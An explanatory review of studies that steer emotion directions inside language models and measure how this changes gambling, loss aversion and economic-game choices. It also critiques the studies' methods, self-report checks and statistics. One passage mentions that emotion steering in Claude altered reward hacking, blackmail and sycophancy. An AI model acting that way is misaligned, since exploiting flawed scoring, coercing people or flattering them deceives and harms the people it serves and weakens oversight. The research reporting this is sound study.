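P(fear) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates match the labels. The direction is w divided by its length. A probe and a difference of averages can give different directions because a probe gives weight to whatever best separates the two groups, even if that is only a small part of the average difference. The choice seems to matter little in practice, since the two methods scored almost identically when Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared them on the same comments.

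Lin and colleagues begin with the average over the other five emotions:

c = μ_fear − μ_others

They steer with a direction from principal component analysis (PCA) instead of c. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and they apply it to a table with one row per fearful text. They describe the rows as mean-centred contrast vectors, but the result depends on which mean they subtract. Suppose three fearful texts differ from the average of the other emotions by (3, 2), (3, 0) and (3, −2), where the first number reflects fear and the second reflects topic. PCA without further centring returns (1, 0), the fear the texts share. If the rows are first centred on their own average, (3, 0), they become (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2), and PCA returns (0, 1), which reflects only topic.

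The published formulas are consistent with both readings, but only the first would reliably produce a fear direction. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction is fear. Lin and colleagues don't describe how they decided, and if they chose the wrong end, steering meant to go towards fear would go away from it.

The choice of comparison texts also affects what the direction represents. In a simplified example, a model's activity has three features: how emotional a text is, how unpleasant it is, and how specifically fearful it is. A fearful text scores (1, 1, 1) and a neutral one (0, 0, 0), so subtracting the neutral score from the fearful one gives (1, 1, 1). Anger, sadness and disgust each score (1, 1, 0), joy scores (1, −1, 0) and surprise scores (1, 0, 0). Subtracting their average, (1, 0.4, 0), from the fearful score gives (0, 0.6, 1), which is mostly fear.

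An anger direction built by comparison with neutral texts would share the first two features with a fear direction built the same way. This makes it harder for Tak and colleagues to find a difference between fear and anger, because the shared part should affect the model's behaviour in the same way under both emotions. Lin and colleagues' comparison texts for fear include angry ones, so steering towards fear is partly steering away from anger. Some of any difference they find between the two emotions could therefore come from how the directions were built.

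| | Lin and colleagues | Tak and colleagues | Sofroniew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 241 event descriptions | Labelled Reddit comments | 1,200 stories per emotion |
| Comparison | Other five emotions | Neutral comments | Average of 171 emotions |
| Method | First principal component | Probe weights, scaled to length one | Difference of averages, minus neutral patterns |
| Layers steered | Middle third | Two, such as 25 and 26 in Qwen3-4B | Several in the middle |
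| Strength | 0.6 to 1.5 | 20 to 40 in Qwen3-4B | 0.5, relative to typical activity |

### Choosing the layers

Early layers mostly process the words themselves, while the last layers prepare the next token. Researchers therefore usually steer the layers in between, where they expect to find more abstract content. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that places emotion in the middle layers. They steer the middle third of every model without tuning the choice, though the best layers may differ between models.

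Tak and colleagues search for the layers and strengths that best balance emotional expression against text quality. They choose layers 25 and 26 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and layers 18 and 19 for Olmo-3-7B-Thinking. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so its middle third ends at about layer 24. Lin and colleagues also test Qwen3-4B but steer it at a different depth, which could explain any disagreement between the two studies' results for that model.

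Tak and colleagues' tuning procedure favours settings that make the model's writing sound emotional. They don't choose settings by looking at the gambles, because that would be circular, but the settings they choose may not be the ones that most affect the model's decisions.

Steering a few layers can work better than steering all of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got their best balance from a narrow band in the middle of the model, layers 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered every layer, they could control the model's tone, but the model often failed to name the emotion when asked.

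The studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Lin and colleagues add the direction at every token, including those in the question. In their main experiments, Tak and colleagues steer only the tokens the model generates, both its reasoning and its answer. Only the first approach can change how the model processes the stated odds as it reads them, but both can change how it uses them afterwards.

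### Why strengths are not comparable

The effect of a strength of 1 depends first on the length of the direction, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also depends on the size of the activity that it joins. A more informative measure is the length of the addition relative to the length of the activity:

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

If the added vector has length 30, r is 0.1 for activity of length 300 and 0.5 for activity of length 60. Sofroniew and colleagues report strengths in roughly this way, relative to the average length of the activity at the layer they steer, so their 0.5 means that the added vector is half as long as typical activity. Tak and colleagues don't adjust for the length of the activity. They recommend strengths of 80 to 100 for Qwen3-8B and 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B, using the same recipe and the same layers.

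The number of steered layers also matters, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Steering the middle third of a 36-layer model means adding a direction at 12 layers. If those directions have length one, as principal components normally do, and point roughly the same way, a strength of 1 adds up to about 12 by the last of them. The gap between Lin and colleagues' strengths of 0.6 to 1.5 and Tak and colleagues' 20 to 40, added at two layers, is therefore smaller than it looks. Even using relative strength would not make the studies fully comparable, since two models can respond differently to equally large changes.

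### What excessive strength destroys

Too much steering can crowd out information the model needs for the task, such as the odds and payoffs of a gamble. Layers typically rescale their input to a standard size before using it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activity and r times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size. That is 89% at r = 0.5, 71% at r = 1, and 45% at r = 2.

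Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured how much steering damaged Llama-3.1-8B's writing. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the model's open-ended answers and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. The unsteered model scored 5.0. In the table, "paired sentences" are everyday sentences, each written in a neutral and an emotional version.

| How the model received the emotion | Strength | Answers with the intended emotion | Correct self-reports | Fluency |
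|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | High | 87% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Two layers, Reddit comments | 3 | 50% | 86% | 4.8 |
| Two layers, Reddit comments | 5 | 75% | 99% | 4.3 |
| All layers, paired sentences | 0.55 | 73% | 2% | 4.5 |
| All layers, paired sentences | 0.80 | 92% | 34% | 2.4 |

The strongest steering produced more emotional answers than the prompt did, but they were barely coherent (1.7 out of 5). Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such cases as failures of the method and keep only settings that score at least 4 for fluency. This is a sensible minimum, though fluent text doesn't guarantee that the model can still compare two payoffs.

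Tak and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-4B's choices less responsive to differences in expected value. Its preferences also became somewhat less consistent as the steering strength increased. Testing several strengths helps to distinguish this kind of breakdown from real caution. Real caution should increase gradually with strength, and better gambles should remain more attractive than worse ones until the steering is strong enough to impair the model's choices.

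### The self-report check

Psychologists who use a film to frighten participants usually check that it worked by asking them how they feel. Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on their Qwen2.5 models, steering one layer at a time and asking each model to report its current emotional state by choosing from the six emotions and "neutral". They used ten prompts and shuffled the order of the options. A layer counted as a success if the intended emotion's label scored higher than every other option.

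Their results cover 88 layers, which matches the combined total for the three Qwen2.5 models in the study (24, 28 and 36). The numbers below show how many of the 88 layers were successful.

| Steered emotion | Strength 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 23 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 16 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
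| Fear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Disgust | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Lin and colleagues cite the rising trend as evidence that their method induces the intended states. Most emotions show this trend, although happiness peaks at strength 20 and anger dips in the middle. The success rates themselves are much weaker evidence. Fear was never the top answer at strengths up to 10, and at best it was the top answer in 7 of 88 layers (8%), compared with about 13 expected from choosing among the seven labels at random. Even anger, which did best at the highest strength, failed in two-thirds of the layers.

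Anger's 20 successes at strength 1 are also hard to interpret. The table has no column for strength zero, so some of them might reflect the model's tendency to choose "anger" even without steering. The other emotions had 3 successes or none at this strength.

The check also differs from the intervention in the games, where Lin and colleagues steer the whole middle third of the model at once, at strengths of 0.6 to 1.5. Only one strength in the check, 1, falls in that range, and the rest run from 4 to 80. Success at a strength of 40 in one layer doesn't show that a strength of 1 in 12 layers induces the same state.

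Roughly converting the game strengths to single-layer equivalents doesn't improve the fear result. If the additions accumulate as described above, strengths of 0.6 to 1.5 over 12 layers add up to about 7 to 18. In the check, single-layer strengths of 8, 10 and 15 made fear the top answer in 0, 0 and 1 of the 88 layers. Spreading the same total over many layers might work better than adding it at one layer, but only a check with the actual game settings could show that. That check would also need to cover the other model families in the games, such as Llama, Phi and Gemma, since Lin and colleagues validated their directions only on Qwen2.5.

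### Whether self-report is a fair check

A model can pass this kind of check too easily, because one of the options is the word "fear" and steering a late layer could produce the right answer just by making that word more likely. When people report fear after a film, psychologists have independent evidence, such as changes in heart rate, that the report reflects more than the word becoming easier to say.

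A model can also fail this check for reasons unrelated to the direction. Developers often train assistants to deny having feelings, which makes them more likely to answer "neutral". Very small models may handle multiple-choice questions badly. Counting only the top answer also hides partial success. If steering raised the probability of "fear" from 1% to 30% while "neutral" stayed at 40%, the layer would still count as a failure. Reporting the change in probability from the unsteered model would avoid this.

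The results of Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that a model's self-report can differ widely from the emotion expressed in its open-ended answers. When they steered all layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the direction from paired sentences at strength 0.55, 73% of its open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but it chose the right label only 2% of the time. With the gentler of the two-layer settings, it chose the right label 86% of the time, but only 50% of its open-ended answers expressed the emotion. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, and neither involves a decision with trade-offs.

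Still, the weak fear result is a problem for Lin and colleagues. The vocabulary effect should have made the check easy to pass, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues reached 99% with a different method on another small model, so small models can pass. The fear direction may have been too weak, or PCA may have picked out something other than fear. If a fear-steered Qwen2.5 model doesn't play like a frightened person, the cause might therefore be the direction rather than how the model connects fear with choice. If its play does change, it remains uncertain whether the direction represents fear.

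### Other ways to validate a direction

One alternative is to test whether the direction responds to emotional situations that were not used to build it. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly Claude's activity pointed along each emotion vector as the model read new prompts. A message about a break-in, from someone whose phone was almost dead, activated the "afraid" vector without naming the emotion. They also wrote prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had just taken for back pain. The vectors' activation changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The words were nearly identical, so the vectors must reflect something about what the dose means.

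These tests show that a direction detects an emotional situation, not that adding it puts the model into an emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues find that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's. The vectors do not by themselves track the assistant's feelings over time. Adding the "afraid" vector at every token might therefore make the whole text seem to be about fear.

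Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use less direct tests from psychology, based on how moods affect the way people complete word fragments, recall words and interpret ambiguous events. A model might complete "_ear" as "fear" or "dear", or continue a story in which a text message arrives late at night from an unknown number. The word fragments have the same vocabulary problem as self-report. The stories are more informative because the model has to invent a threat to give a frightened reading. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues score the stories by the emotion in the text, so a gloomy tone could be enough to pass the test without any threat.

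The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues comes closer to measuring a decision. They compared all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

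They then steered half of the activities with each of 35 emotion vectors. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half of the time would then be chosen about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across the 35 vectors, the shift closely followed the vector's original correlation with Claude's preferences (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect Claude's choices rather than only correlating with them.

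Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment is less informative about risk or bargaining, because the choices had no payoffs, probabilities or opponents, and they applied the emotion to one of the options. The other main behaviours they report changing are reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), blackmail and sycophancy. None of these is an economic game, so the evidence for such games still comes from much smaller models. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude because its weights are not public, but they could apply the method to any open model that writes competent stories. Using this method in the gambles and bargaining games would test whether a more carefully validated fear direction gives clearer results.

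## Choosing the task and measuring the shift

An emotion direction can affect how a model decides without changing its choices in a particular game. The model's answers may already be as high or low as the game allows, or the model may be repeating material about the game from its training data. Researchers also have to summarize hundreds of answers in a few numbers, and the same answers can look like a strong emotional effect or like noise depending on which numbers they choose.

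### What a usable task needs

The unsteered model should choose each option some of the time. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models play the dictator game. Google's Gemma 3 consistently gave nothing, so no emotion could make it less generous. Because its answers never varied, Cook and colleagues also couldn't estimate how much weight it put on equality.

A baseline near 0% or 100% can also make random disruption of the model's answers look like an emotional effect. Suppose an unsteered model rejects 1 of 10 ultimatum offers, and steering has a 20% chance of reversing each answer. On average, 1.8 of the 9 acceptances become rejections and 0.2 rejections become acceptances, so the rejection rate rises from 10% to 26%. This would look like the predicted effect of disgust. If the unsteered model had rejected 5 of the 10 offers, the reversals would have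 cancelled out on average.

However, a baseline near 50% can mean that the model isn't responding to the content of the options. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. The non-reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B chose mostly based on the order of the options, which made it look indifferent to the unknown odds. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one option, but researchers have to compare answers across the two orders to detect it.

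Small changes in wording can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise the player dividing the money, it recommended giving away about 1%. When they described the same game in the third person and asked it to play that role, it gave about 44%. Steering might change a model's offers just by making it write like a participant instead of an adviser.

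A good task also varies the payoffs, because a cautious model and one that has stopped comparing amounts could make the same choice on a single gamble. Tak and colleagues combine four sure amounts, from 10 to 100 dollars, with eight probabilities and ten levels of expected value, which makes 320 gambles. They leave out a 50% chance of winning because it might prompt a stock answer. Their ultimatum game uses pots of 5 to 15 dollars and includes every whole-dollar offer below half the pot, for a total of 47 offers.

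Finally, the model should not recognise the experiment. Cook and colleagues found references to the economics literature in models' reasoning. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified a dictator game offer of 40% partly by claiming that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%, which is a fact about the ultimatum game. In the dictator game it was playing, Phi 4 would have kept the whole pot if its offer had been rejected, so it seems to have recalled a similar game instead of working out the payoffs of this one.

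One proposed remedy, which Cook and colleagues attribute to Gui and Toubia (2023), is to tell the model how the experimental conditions differ so that it doesn't have to guess. This would defeat the purpose of an emotion study, because naming the emotion under test would turn an injected emotion into an instructed one. The alternative is to hide the game in an unfamiliar story.

### Familiar games in unfamiliar stories

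Lin and colleagues keep the structure of their seven games (the available actions, what each player knows and how the payoffs rank) and take the stories from three sources.

The first is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe. Lin and colleagues use a program to search records of matches in which players could not send messages for moments that resemble one of the seven games. For a trust game, one player must become more exposed to attack by another, who later gets a chance to return the favour. For an ultimatum game, one player must credibly threaten to capture a centre, and the other player's response must decide whether the threat succeeds. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites each episode as a short narrative with a list of options.

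The second source is StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time. The program searches recorded matches for moments when a player's investment pattern changes sharply. A rapid military build-up becomes an escalation game, while a contest for a new base, in which both sides lose what they invest, becomes a sealed-bid auction.

For the third source, Lin and colleagues take job titles from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people, and have GPT-4.1-mini write workplace situations with the structure of a chosen game. An automatic check rejects situations that break the game's rules or don't suit the job.

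The three sources supply about 17,000 scenarios. Two of the researchers read 80 random scenarios for each game and agreed just over 85% of the time on whether a scenario fitted the game's definition. A mislabelled scenario weakens the comparison with people, because the behaviour predicted for people in, say, an ultimatum game may not apply to it.

Lin and colleagues remove emotional wording from the answer options by rewriting any that contain words listed in WordNet-Affect, a dictionary of emotion-related terms. They don't describe doing the same for the stories, so a story about an ally massing troops on the border could still provoke an integral emotion in addition to the one that researchers inject.

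They also screened scenarios statistically, using only unsteered answers. A useful scenario separates models with different tendencies. For example, a model that usually rejects offers should be more likely to reject the offer in that scenario. Estimates of how well each scenario separated models changed too much between repeated fits of the full pool, so they kept only the most stable scenarios, 10 to 12 for each role and 78 in total. This smaller set has no auction or beauty contest scenarios. The main results include the auction, so at least some of them come from scenarios that did not go through this final screening.

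The stories make memorised answers less likely, but they also make the payoffs less exact. A model can calculate the expected value of a 40% chance of 50 dollars, but not of a threatened supply centre. Lin and colleagues therefore measure only how far the answers move. Tak and colleagues use textbook gambles with exact numbers, so they can also try to estimate why the answers move.

### A model of risky choice

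For a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G, the difference in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S

Tak and colleagues use a more flexible formula for players who care about more than the average payoff:

ΔU = w(p)·u(G) − u(S)

Here u is the subjective value of an amount of money and w is the weight that the player gives to a probability. They take u to be a power function:

u(x) = x^ρ

If the exponent ρ is 1, $100 is worth twice as much as $50. If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which makes large prizes less tempting.

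This is enough to reverse the choice between 5 dollars for certain and a 10% chance of 100 dollars, where expected value favours the gamble. With undistorted probabilities and ρ = 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.10 × 100^0.7 ≈ 2.5 and the sure amount 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1, so the player takes the 5 dollars. The two options are equally good when

5^ρ = 0.10 × 100^ρ

This simplifies to 20^ρ = 10, so ρ = ln 10 / ln 20 ≈ 0.77. The player prefers the sure amount when ρ is below that value.

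For the weight, Tak and colleagues use a formula named after the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the stated probability. Raising β makes the player more pessimistic about every chance of winning. Lowering α while β stays at 1 makes the player overweight chances below about 37% and underweight larger ones.

Pessimism can reverse the example just as well as a low exponent can. With ρ = 1, the player takes the 5 dollars if the 10% chance counts for less than 5%. This creates a problem for anyone who wants to know which of the two has changed. The sure amount S* that a player finds exactly as good as the gamble is

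S* = G·exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α]

Only the ratio β/ρ appears in this formula, so reducing ρ from 1 to 0.8 has the same effect on S* as raising β from 1 to 1.25. Tak and colleagues publish separate curves for probability weighting and for the value of money, but a change in both curves under fear could reflect a single effect. Asking the model separately for a probability estimate, as experimenters can do with people, would help show whether probability weighting or the value of money has changed.

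### From values to choices

People and models don't always choose the option with the higher value, especially when the values are close. Tak and colleagues therefore convert the difference in value into a probability:

P(gamble) = σ(τ·ΔU + b)

As in the emotion probe, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The sensitivity τ determines how sharply the player's choices respond to value, and b is a general bias towards or away from gambling. In their first analysis, they set ρ = 1 and w(p) = p, which makes ΔU equal to ΔEV, and estimate only τ and b.

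The two numbers distinguish caution from a loss of sensitivity. The percentages below are the chance of gambling for three invented players.

| Expected value of the gamble, compared with the sure amount | Unsteered (τ = 0.5, b = 0) | More cautious (τ = 0.5, b = −2.5) | Less sensitive (τ = 0.1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars lower | 8% | 1% | 38% |
| Equal | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 5 dollars higher | 92% | 50% | 62% |
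| 10 dollars higher | 99% | 92% | 73% |

The cautious player demands a better gamble but still takes one that is good enough. The less sensitive player refuses more good gambles and accepts more bad ones. If an experiment offered only good gambles, both players would accept fewer of them, and a researcher might attribute both results to fear.

Tak and colleagues use only gambles with expected values within about 15% of the sure amount, which limits what this method can detect. With undistorted probabilities, a perfectly consistent player with ρ = 0.7 would refuse all 320 gambles. When instructed fear brings gambling close to zero across the whole range, the result could therefore reflect either moderate caution or a refusal to gamble whatever the payoff. Adding a few gambles worth two or three times the sure amount would distinguish the two.

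### Measuring aversion to losses

To measure sensitivity to losses, Tak and colleagues offer a coin toss that wins G dollars or loses L dollars, and the model accepts it or takes nothing. Both amounts run from 5 to 14 dollars, which gives 100 combinations. They fit the answers with

P(accept) = σ(c₀ + c_G·G + c_L·L)

and calculate loss aversion as

λ = −c_L / c_G

If each extra dollar of possible gain adds 0.5 to the sum inside the brackets and each extra dollar of possible loss subtracts 1, then λ = 2. With c₀ = 0, the model accepts half the time when the gain is twice the loss. With c₀ = −2, the gain must be 4 dollars higher for the model to accept half the time. Tak and colleagues compare this extra amount to an entry fee. Since λ is 2 in both cases, reporting only λ would leave out the added reluctance.

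The range of amounts is again narrow. The gain is more than twice the loss in only 6 of the 100 coin tosses, and the highest ratio is 14 to 5, or 2.8. If a model refuses every toss, as happens under instructed fear, the formula can't produce an estimate, so Tak and colleagues draw a substitute line 5% above the highest ratio the model refused. That puts λ at about 2.9, a number that comes from their choice of amounts and not from the model's answers.

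The signs of the fitted numbers help check whether a model understood the task. In some models that answer without reasoning, c_L was positive, which would mean that a larger possible loss made them more willing to accept. Tak and colleagues reasonably take this as a failure to understand the task, not as a preference for losing money.

### Checking for coherent preferences

Fitting these formulas produces values for ρ and λ even if a model answers at random. As Cook and colleagues explain, economists can infer what someone values from their choices only if the choices are consistent with one another.

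Tak and colleagues therefore begin with four consistency conditions, or axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a player's choices satisfy all four, we can assign values to the outcomes so that the player always picks the option with the highest expected value.

| Axiom | What it requires | How Tak and colleagues test it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The player can compare any two options | Ask the same question twice with the options swapped, such as 100 dollars today or 105 tomorrow, and look for the same answer |
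| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Ask about all three pairs from a set of three options, including moral choices such as lying to save a life |
| Continuity | A good enough chance of something better can match a sure amount | Offer 20 dollars or a gamble between 30 and 10, raise the chance of 30 in steps of 5 points, and look for a single switch |
| Independence | Adding the same extra outcome to both options doesn't reverse the choice | Compare two options, then mix each with the same chance of a third outcome and ask again |

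Models that reason before answering complied more often than models that answer directly. In the gambles, the choices of models that answer directly often barely responded to expected value. Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for using such models in economic games, and they estimate preferences only for models that reason.

This conclusion is awkward for Lin and colleagues, whose main results come from small models answering without written reasoning. They don't fit a utility function, so they can measure a change in choices even if the choices are incoherent. But to interpret fewer investments in the trust game as less trust, they have to assume the model's choices respond to what it stands to gain or lose.

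Emotion steering modestly lowered compliance on average over anger, joy, sadness and fear, whether the emotion was instructed or injected. Tak and colleagues take this drop to mean that steering partly disrupts the model's preferences rather than only changing them. For the rest of the study, they treat the steered model as approximately rational, usually steering Qwen-3-4B at a strength of 35. This is defensible if the drop is small, but an average over four emotions can't show whether it is larger for fear or anger alone.

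The prompts for the continuity and independence tests also instruct the model to maximize its monetary gain, while the gambles set no goal. A fear-steered model could pass these tests by following the instruction and still choose incoherently when the prompt gives it no goal.

A lower independence score may not indicate confusion. A player with ρ = 1, β = 1 and α = 0.65 gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.69, and so prefers 30 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 40, since 0.69 × 40 ≈ 27. If each option is instead played only 25% of the time and otherwise pays nothing, the choice is between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 40. The weights are now 0.29 and 0.26, so the options are worth about 8.7 and 10.2, and the player's preference reverses. Human-like probability weighting can therefore violate independence systematically. If steering distorts how a model weighs odds, as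 the human studies lead one to expect, the model's independence score may fall because it is behaving like a person.

A model that passes such tests in one setting may still be incoherent in another. Cook and colleagues found that models' choices in the dictator game hardly changed with the amount of money at stake. But in a job-search task, where models accept or reject a series of offers, their choices were much harder to explain with a stable set of preferences.

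### Drift magnitude and aligned drift

Lin and colleagues compare each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question. If y₀ is the unsteered answer, yₑ the answer under an emotion and R the range of possible answers, then

drift magnitude = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

aligned drift = average of d·(yₑ − y₀) / R

The number d is 1 if human studies predict that the emotion increases the behaviour, −1 if they predict a decrease, and 0 if the prediction is neutral. Dividing by R puts yes-or-no answers and amounts of money on the same scale.

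Suppose a model responds to ten ultimatum offers, with each response scored 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, so that R = 1. Steering turns three acceptances into rejections and one rejection into an acceptance. Four of the ten answers change, so the drift magnitude is 4/10 = 0.4. The aligned drift is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2 if human studies predict more rejection, and −0.2 if they predict less.

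If steering had changed two answers in each direction, the drift magnitude would still be 0.4, but the aligned drift would be 0. Emotion steering can therefore change a model's answers substantially without moving them towards human behaviour, and Lin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the Gemma models. Such a model would look highly emotional if we measured only the drift magnitude.

Aligned drift has its own weakness, because it doesn't penalize a model for moving when people don't. It ignores any movement where the prediction is neutral, which is the case for 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion in the prediction table. If sadness made a model completely stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where the table predicts little effect, the model's aligned drift would be 0, the same as if its behavior hadn't changed.

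### Ruling out chance

Under greedy decoding, a language model always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt normally gives the same answer. Under sampling, it draws each token at random, weighted by probability. Tak and colleagues use greedy decoding, and so do Lin and colleagues for their main results. The percentages in such studies come from varying the payoffs and the wording, not from asking the same question repeatedly.

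Greedy decoding makes results easier to reproduce but hides how much a preference has changed. Suppose a model chooses between "accept" and "reject" without reasoning first. Lowering the probability of "reject" from 51% to 49% changes its answer, while lowering it from 99% to 60% does not, even though the second effect is far larger.

Sampling reveals these changes but inflates drift magnitude. If a model rejects an offer half the time, its choices will differ in half of all pairs of unsteered runs, giving a drift magnitude of 0.5 without any emotion steering. Researchers who use sampling therefore need to subtract the drift between unsteered runs or compare overall rates.

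Lin and colleagues repeated their analysis with sampling and compared rates in each of 378 combinations of three Qwen2.5 models, seven games, six emotions and three strengths. They found a statistically significant change in 256 combinations (68%), and the direction of the effect was inconsistent between repeats in 71 (19%). Most effects therefore don't depend on greedy decoding. But Lin and colleagues chose Qwen2.5 because it had shown the highest aligned drift, so other families may be less stable.

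For greedy answers, they use McNemar's test, which suits pairs of answers to the same question. The test counts only the questions where steering changed the answer, and compares the split between the two directions with what coin tosses would produce. In the ultimatum example, three of the four changes were towards rejection. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time, so these ten offers don't show that steering favours rejection. With 100 offers and the same proportions, 30 changes against 10, the figure falls to about 0.2%. An even split, such as 20 and 20, would never be significant, however large the drift magnitude.

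A hundred answers from Qwen-3-4B are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer each from a hundred people. A significant result can show that the effect extends to similar questions put to Qwen-3-4B, but researchers would need to test other models to show that it extends to them.

Testing six emotions on 23 models makes 138 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about 7 could look significant even if steering did nothing. Lin and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With five results, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.30, only the first two pass, although four are below 0.05. Lin and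 colleagues apply the correction separately to each chart of results, so it offers less protection to a reader who searches all the charts for the most striking effect.

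## Results for gambles, losses and hazard judgements

Adding a fear direction makes small models more cautious in two different settings. Qwen3-4B gambles less when it can take a sure sum of money instead, and a model shown photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings judges more of them unsafe. The gambles have stated odds and no correct answer, while the building judgements can be checked against expert inspectors' grades.

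### Gambling without steering

When Qwen3-4B reasons before answering, it follows expected value closely. Tak and colleagues found that it nearly always took the sure amount when the lottery was worth less and nearly always gambled when it was worth more. Its fitted utility exponent ρ was close to 1, and it weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated. The prompts set no goal, so maximizing the average payoff appears to be the model's default.

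Half of the 320 gambles are worth more than the sure amount and half are worth less, so a model that consistently calculates which option is worth more gambles about half the time. This baseline leaves room for steering to raise or lower the rate. Few people calculate so consistently, so a steered model can change in the same direction as people but from a different baseline.

### Fear and anger in gambles

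Qwen3-4B gambled less with the fear direction added, but it was still more likely to gamble when the lottery was better. The shift grew with steering strength, until the strongest steering made the model's choices less responsive to payoffs.

As fear steering increased, the fitted exponent ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. This sounds like a small change, but it greatly affects which gambles are acceptable. A player who weighs the odds correctly finds the lottery and the sure amount equally good when

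pG / S = p^(1 − 1/ρ)

The left side is the lottery's expected value as a multiple of the sure amount. The table shows how much that expected value must exceed the sure amount before this player takes the lottery.

| Chance of winning | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% more | 35% more |
| 50% | 4% more | 19% more |
| 70% | 2% more | 9% more |

No lottery had an expected value more than about 15% above the sure amount. A perfectly consistent player with an exponent of ρ = 0.95 would accept about 150 of the 320 gambles, while one with ρ = 0.8 would accept only about 25. Qwen3-4B isn't perfectly consistent, so these figures are not its actual gambling rates. A player with an exponent below about 0.72 would refuse every gamble, so 0.8 is close to the lowest exponent that these gambles can measure.

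Fear also changed the fitted probability weights. Qwen3-4B underweighted small and moderate chances of winning but weighted large chances almost normally. In Prelec's formula, both α and β rose with steering strength. If both were 1.2, for example, a 30% chance would count as 22% and a 70% chance as 71%.

Part of this may be the same caution showing up in a second parameter. The table shows that a lower ρ alone makes unlikely prizes much less attractive than likely ones, and a lower ρ can't be told apart from a higher β using the certainty equivalents in Tak and colleagues' study. The rise in α is a separate change, because no value of ρ can produce the same effect. But Tak and colleagues cite no human study of how fear affects probability weighting, only one on happiness, so it is hard to say that the changed weights match human behaviour.

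The result for anger is less clear. Tak and colleagues describe the effects of injected emotion on gambling as generally consistent with human studies, which would mean that injected anger increases gambling. But they explicitly report an increase only for instructed anger, and they give no fitted exponent for injected anger, as they do for fear.

The fear and anger directions should share whatever is common to unpleasant text. If anger increased gambling despite this, that would be good evidence of an effect specific to anger. The fall in gambling under fear is not good evidence of an effect specific to fear, because any direction that made a model pessimistic could cause it.

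### Losses and the entry fee

In the coin tosses, the unsteered Qwen3-4B accepted when the possible gain was larger than the possible loss, so its loss aversion λ was about 1. Fear made it demand more. There are two ways to do this, and the line that separates acceptance from refusal can contain both:

G = λL + k

Here k is the extra amount that Tak and colleagues compare to an entry fee. The following invented players show the difference.

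| Possible loss | Gain needed with λ = 1, k = 0 | With λ = 1, k = 4 | With λ = 1.5, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 5.00 | 9.00 | 7.50 |
| 8 dollars | 8.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 14 dollars | 14.00 | 18.00 | 21.00 |

Tak and colleagues describe the effect of injected fear in two ways. In the main text, they report an entry fee. In the appendix on steering strength, they attribute the large fee mainly to instructed fear and report that injected fear raises λ from about 1 to about 1.5 as the strength increases. The fitted line could have both an entry fee and a higher λ, but the two support different conclusions.

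An entry fee isn't loss aversion in the usual sense. A loss-averse player gives each dollar lost more weight than each dollar won, so the extra gain they demand grows with the possible loss. A player who demands the same extra 4 dollars whatever the possible loss weighs gains and losses equally and has some other reason to refuse. They may dislike uncertainty or be reluctant to say "accept". Researchers could test for such reasons by offering a coin toss that pays either 1 or 3 dollars, when refusing pays nothing. The toss can't lose money, so loss aversion could not explain a refusal.

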